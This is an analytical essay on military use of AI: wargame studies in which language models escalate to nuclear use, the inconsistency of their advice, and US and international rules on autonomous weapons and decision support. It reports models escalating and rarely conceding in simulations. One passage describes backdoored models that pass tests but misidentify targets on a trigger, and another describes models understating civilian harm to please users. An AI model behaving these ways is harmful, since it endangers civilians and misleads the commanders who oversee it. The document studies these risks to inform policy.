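In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), who both use wargames in their own research, call games played entirely by models a "category error". They argue that a wargame exists to study how people judge and argue under pressure, as when RAND's players struggled to interpret a one-ship blockade. A game between models provides data about models but very little about how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would unfold.

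This is a good objection to some of Payne's claims, such as the suggestion that the games challenge the theory of a nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945. Panda and Reddie accept that such games can be used to study the models themselves, and the objection does not count against that use. An army choosing a model as an adviser needs data about how models behave, and Payne's main reason for the research is that models are beginning to support human strategists.

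Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war that has begun. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts. Rivera's team suggested a similar explanation in 2024.

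The explanation is plausible but untested. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with much more text about restraint, and having both play the same games. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a much simpler experiment, replaying part of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Adding a summary of escalation research, about 50 words long, to the model's instructions lowered its average escalation score by 8 percent. Telling it to write down strategies for de-escalation before it acted lowered the score by 57 percent.

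Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result is encouraging, but they ran only ten games with each set of instructions. None of the games with the de-escalation prompt included a nuclear strike, which is still consistent with a true rate of one game in four. And if a sentence or two can make a model less likely to escalate, other sentences can probably make escalation more likely.

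Panda and Reddie are less accurate about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They read Payne as blaming it for escalation, but Payne suggests it restrained GPT-5.2 up to a point. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base, which lacked such training, fits Payne's view better.

### Abstract scenarios and rules that reward force

Another critic, Leo Keay, finds Payne's scenarios too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Keay describes simulations of specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The models received military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. They tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional campaign, well before their country's survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate or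 bargaining.

Keay gives no figures, so these results are hard to compare with Payne's. Keay also reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. But Keay drew on such exercises in designing the simulations, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the model had never seen their lessons.

A more specific problem with Payne's game is its scoring. After each turn, the side that had taken the more forceful action gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game outright. A concession would therefore normally have lost a model more territory. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the rules didn't penalize civilian deaths. Payne is alarmed that no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing, but people might have played the same way under these rules.

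To find out whether the rules or the models led to nuclear use, people would have to play the same game. Payne had no human players, and Lamparth's experts played a different game against no live opponent. If experts playing Payne's game also used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be the likely cause. If they rarely did, that would be much better evidence of a difference between people and models. Another simple test would be to change the scoring so that using nuclear weapons lowered a player's score by more than gaining territory could raise it.

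*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models without an opponent or a score. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of these, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to those 76 scenarios, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

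GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games rather than individual choices, and an average game contained about 31 choices. Models that each chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time, independently from turn to turn, would do so at least once in about 47 percent of such games. That is still well short of 81 or 95 percent, so the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as Payne's scoring and scenarios or a live opponent who also escalates.

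Jensen and colleagues also checked whether a fixed list of options pushes models towards force. They repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear topics. Most of the alternatives they proposed were variations on the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one of the 40 included a nuclear element. Twelve differed from the model's usual earlier answer; eight of these moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The fixed list therefore probably distorts the results a little, but it doesn't account for most of the nuclear threats.

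### The same question, a different answer

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an adviser. Jensen's team put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. That share was 13 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model.

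If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, most officers who ask it once will not learn that it ever does. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking, and would have an 89 percent chance of getting that recommendation within ten tries. Software could instead ask the question many times and show the spread of answers, but matching answers may all share one error, as with drones that run the same software. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended nuclear use most often.

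Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, is only a partial remedy. In Elbaum and Panter's game, it lowered escalation scores by 48 percent and made them more predictable. But Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that even at a temperature of zero, models gave different advice when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording changed the advice more than randomness did. The models in this study wrote their advice to the president in their own words, so a menu of options did not cause the inconsistency. The five models tested are now old, but Jensen's results suggest that newer ones still have the problem.

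Shrivastava and colleagues cite research showing that inconsistent answers can indicate that a model is making something up. Staff can use inconsistency as an easy warning sign, but they would miss an invention that the model repeats every time. None of these crisis experiments measured how often models invent facts, and they are poorly suited to measuring it because the scenario supplies nearly all the facts. A model working through thousands of real intelligence reports has far more opportunity to report a missile battery that does not exist.

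The answers also depended on which country the models were advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. But if an American analyst asked a model what North Korea was likely to do, an exaggerated answer could raise leaders' estimate of the chance of an attack, much as a false alarm does.

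### From the model's answer to a person's decision

For this reason, the predictions in Payne's games may be more relevant to advice than the moves. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression. Gemini tended to predict too much, but it twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs just before they came true. A leader who relied on those predictions could have made a disastrous decision even if the model had never recommended a nuclear strike.

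An adviser can also cause errors of omission. If a model never suggests a concession, a leader may not notice that one was possible. Payne's games give reason to worry about this, but they do not establish it because of how they were scored. When Jensen's team simply asked for a recommendation, Gemini 3.1 Pro advised against any escalation in 58 percent of its answers.

None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes what people do in a crisis, and Jensen's team leaves that to future research. Results from other fields are mixed. Physicians followed wrong diagnoses from a language model, while Israeli soldiers were wary of targeting software. A game like Lamparth's could test the effect of a model's advice by giving it to some expert teams, giving others the same advice under a human analyst's name, and giving the rest none. The researchers could also plant an invented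 fact in the advice and count how many teams checked it before acting.

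## Rules for military AI and what they leave out

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, did not apply to the Maven software that reportedly recommended striking the school in Minab, because Maven is not a weapon. Most international texts on military AI have a similar gap. They govern weapon attacks and leaders' launch orders, but many of the errors in the earlier cases began before that, in a sensor, a database or a list of names.

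### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The Pentagon had a diplomatic reason to keep the wording, which CNAS (2023) described as a centrepiece of the American position on autonomous weapons at the UN.

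The phrase does not mean that a person must approve every attack, but other parts of the directive make it more specific. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from the operator. Engineers have to test it against an enemy who adapts. The display has to show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. If Patriot had met the display requirement in 2003, the crew might have known that readying the launchers would also fire them, and Lieutenant White might have survived.

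Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, and Patriot fits this description. A lighter process makes sense because nobody has time to deliberate over each interception of an incoming missile, but the exemption covers a kind of weapon that has already shot down friendly aircraft.

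Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous even if software finds the targets, ranks them and prompts the operator, as long as the operator decides which to attack. It sets no minimum time for each decision, so an officer who approves one proposal every 12 seconds from a group of 50 drones would still be using a semi-autonomous system. A drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model would need the review, because no one has selected a particular tank.

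The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

### Advice falls outside the rule

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves a critical gap. They contend that software that only advises still shapes the choice before a person sees it, and that officials have paid it little attention because they assume it preserves human judgment.

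They list several ways such software could fail. An enemy might corrupt the training data, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misidentifies targets when a particular signal appears. A model might also understate civilian harm because its users prefer low estimates. Researchers have seen these kinds of failures in experiments with frontier models, though none of the cases in Gaza or Iran clearly involved one.

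The best argument for extending the directive comes from one of its less noticed clauses. Before approving a new autonomous weapon for use, the senior officials must verify that somebody is monitoring changes in the weapon's "data inputs" that could cause failures. If the same rule had applied to Maven, somebody would have had to ask how old the entries in the target database were, though the rule would not have stopped a commander from cutting the final review short.

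Witnesses discussed the same problem on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told its members that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Officers who used Lavender said the army had told them to treat its output almost as an order, so they apparently lacked the ability to challenge it.

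### Pressure to go faster, and bills in Congress

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around what AI can now do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". ARI interprets this as a judgment, shared by the previous administration, that moving slowly is riskier than moving before officials have settled questions of safety and oversight. The strategy doesn't strictly contradict the directive, since a service can buy software quickly and still test its weapons. But the strategy puts the most pressure on planning and intelligence work, which the directive doesn't cover.

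The 2023 directive was still in force in September 2026, but other policies had changed. In June President Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). The same month, Bloomberg reported a revision of American targeting doctrine. According to a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), people initiate actions under current rules, but the new text describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. If the summary is accurate, people's role could shift from approving attacks to vetoing them.

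Both chambers of Congress put new rules on military AI into their drafts of the 2027 defence bill. The House version would make the Pentagon revise its policy to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The House version leaves most of the policy's content to the Pentagon.

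The Senate committee's version is more specific about what systems must do. Its requirements, listed in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), include a way for operators to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. In the same text, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The version would also ban lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The strength of that ban depends partly on the quoted phrase, which the Pentagon has left undefined since 2012.

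Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee. Neither bill was law in early December.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work.

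Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

Courts have ruled differently because the Pentagon used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the security argument. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer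 (2026).

The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a model that its maker could change or restrict during a war, though this applies to some extent to any supplier that keeps updating its software. Anthropic's worry about reliability is also reasonable, but the limit it sought on weapons would not have prevented the strike on Minab, because Claude was part of a decision-support system there and a person approved the attack.

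Such a rule is also weak in a contract, because the Pentagon can buy from a company that demands fewer restrictions. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, and Paul Scharre said in June that Congress should pass laws on military AI. Scharre wanted a general framework that would leave the Pentagon room to adapt as the technology changes.

### Promises between governments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under one clause, governments should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Skitka's experiments suggest that such training can reduce errors of commission but may do little about errors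 of omission. The declaration is not binding and has no inspections. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch complains that texts like the declaration use abstract language about "responsibility" that could obscure duties governments already have under the laws of war.

Nuclear pledges are clearer but narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate's draft bill would turn a similar promise into American law by banning AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

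These promises would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but they do not cover the software that produces warnings. A president could order a launch because an AI system had mistaken clouds for missiles without breaking the promise Biden made to Xi.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on the risks of AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. Its scope better fits the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, because warning data passes through those systems. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against this one.

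On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Geneva process works by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there.

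A good text could address drones like the one that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia by limiting where and for how long they operate, or by requiring a link through which somebody can call them off. It would probably not cover Maven or Lavender. Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. The two kinds of system are similar enough to justify joint talks but different enough to justify separate ones, so Blanchard and Bruun think the choice will depend on political will.

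A separate process looks better now that the Geneva experts have a deadline. Adding a second, less familiar subject to their talks would give reluctant governments another reason to delay. Countries already discuss military AI more broadly at the UN, where they held informal exchanges in June 2026.

### Matching remedies to failures

The proposed remedies address different errors, and each would have done little in some of the earlier cases:

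| Remedy | Where it would help most | Where it would help little |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time for each decision | Weapons that would otherwise attack within a second or two | Lavender, whose reviewers reportedly took about 20 seconds |
| Testing before use | Patriot's overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Minab, if Maven worked as designed on old data |
| Logs | Lavender, where they could show what each officer checked | A first mistake, if nobody reads the logs until afterwards |
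| Reports of incidents and near misses | Patriot, whose classification errors had appeared in tests | A wrong database entry that nobody has noticed |
| Slower procedures | Minab, where the building was not going to move | The Vincennes, whose captain had less than four minutes |
| Hotlines | An alert that a rival might mistake for preparations to attack | An exchange between machines that is over in seconds |

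ARI's proposed five-second minimum would not have changed any of the main cases in which a person decided to attack. Even the operator who shot down Flight 752 reportedly had ten seconds. White's death is closer to what the rule is meant to prevent, but ARI would exempt urgent defensive systems.

ARI's second proposal is more promising. Before winning a contract, a company would have to get its software through checks on robustness and oversight, and document the software's training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI argues that by the time a system is in service, its design has largely fixed how well anyone can supervise it. Human Rights Watch doubts that tests can fully show how opaque software will behave, and warns that data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

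Testing also needs staff. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Logs and incident reports take comparatively little effort to keep. They could show how often NORAD's computers produced internal faults or whether AI had played a part in particular airstrikes in 2026, questions the military could not answer. Commanders could also use logs during a campaign. If officers' median time on a target fell from ten minutes to 20 seconds in a week, a supervisor could see the drop before the next target list went out.

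The House and Senate drafts would both set up incident reporting, and the Senate's would include near misses. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the House plan one of the bill's most "disruptive" provisions, because it would push the Pentagon to report on matters it does not want overseen. Officers may also avoid reporting their own mistakes if doing so can end their careers. Civil aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report errors in good faith, and a military system would probably need something similar.

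Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, and operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The review requirement matters more. In Mosier's experiments, pilots who were told they would be accountable were not noticeably more careful, and a named officer handling 300 targets an hour would be accountable for decisions that nobody could check.

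Slower procedures would have the best chance of preventing another Minab. Analysts could be required to look at a recent satellite image and search public sources for the address before anyone strikes a fixed target. At ten minutes each, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or 14 people working one 12-hour shift. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost about $33,000, a small fraction of the price of one Tomahawk. The Pentagon has tightened its target reviews since the strike, but these are internal procedures that commanders can just as easily loosen.

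Human Rights Watch makes a legal argument for the same remedy. The laws of war already require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The group argues that a military cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by choosing a faster method. Under this argument, the captain of the Vincennes could still cite time pressure in his defence, but the planners of a long-prepared air campaign could not.

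It also calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until governments put safeguards in place. A moratorium would have stopped officers from adopting Lavender's lists automatically. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the wrong entry predated Maven. People could have planned the same strike from that entry by hand, as they did with the Chinese embassy in 1999.

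Hotlines are meant to limit escalation. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Such a call has limited value to the side that sees the missiles, because a real attacker would also deny attacking. It is more useful for explaining one's own behaviour. In June 1980, for example, Washington could have told Moscow that US bombers had started their engines because of a computer fault.

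A call to a rival also helps only if the rival answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Even an answered call would be too slow once two drone swarms were firing at each other. To address this, Michael Horowitz and Scharre have suggested an agreement on autonomous vehicles modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how warships behave near one another. Engineers could program such rules into the drones in advance.

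### Vague terms, lost speed and cheating

American officials defend "appropriate levels" of judgment as deliberately flexible, because a missile interceptor and a planned air strike need different kinds of supervision. A single fixed standard would fit badly, but the Pentagon could set different standards for different tasks. For planned strikes, it could set three requirements that an inspector could check: the approving officer must see the original evidence, consult one source that the software did not use, and have the authority to refuse without giving a reason. The definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's terms instead of replacing them.

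A more serious objection is that a force that waits for approval may lose to one that does not, and a drone that cannot act alone may be useless once jammed. This is a strong reason to exempt air defence, and a fairly strong one to let drones pursue targets that a commander has already approved. It is a weak reason to skip checks on buildings that have stood in the same place for years. Unreliable automation also weakens a force, as American commanders found when they had to do without Patriot for the rest of the 2003 invasion.

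Rivals may also cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval to attack and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia shows that after an attack, investigators can sometimes find out how a drone worked, but only if they recover it and can read its code. A treaty banning autonomous attacks would therefore be hard to enforce, and a government might reasonably hesitate to give up a capability in return for a rival's promise.

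The objection is much weaker against rules that a country adopts to prevent its own mistakes. The United States can check the age of its own target data without knowing whether Iran or China does the same.
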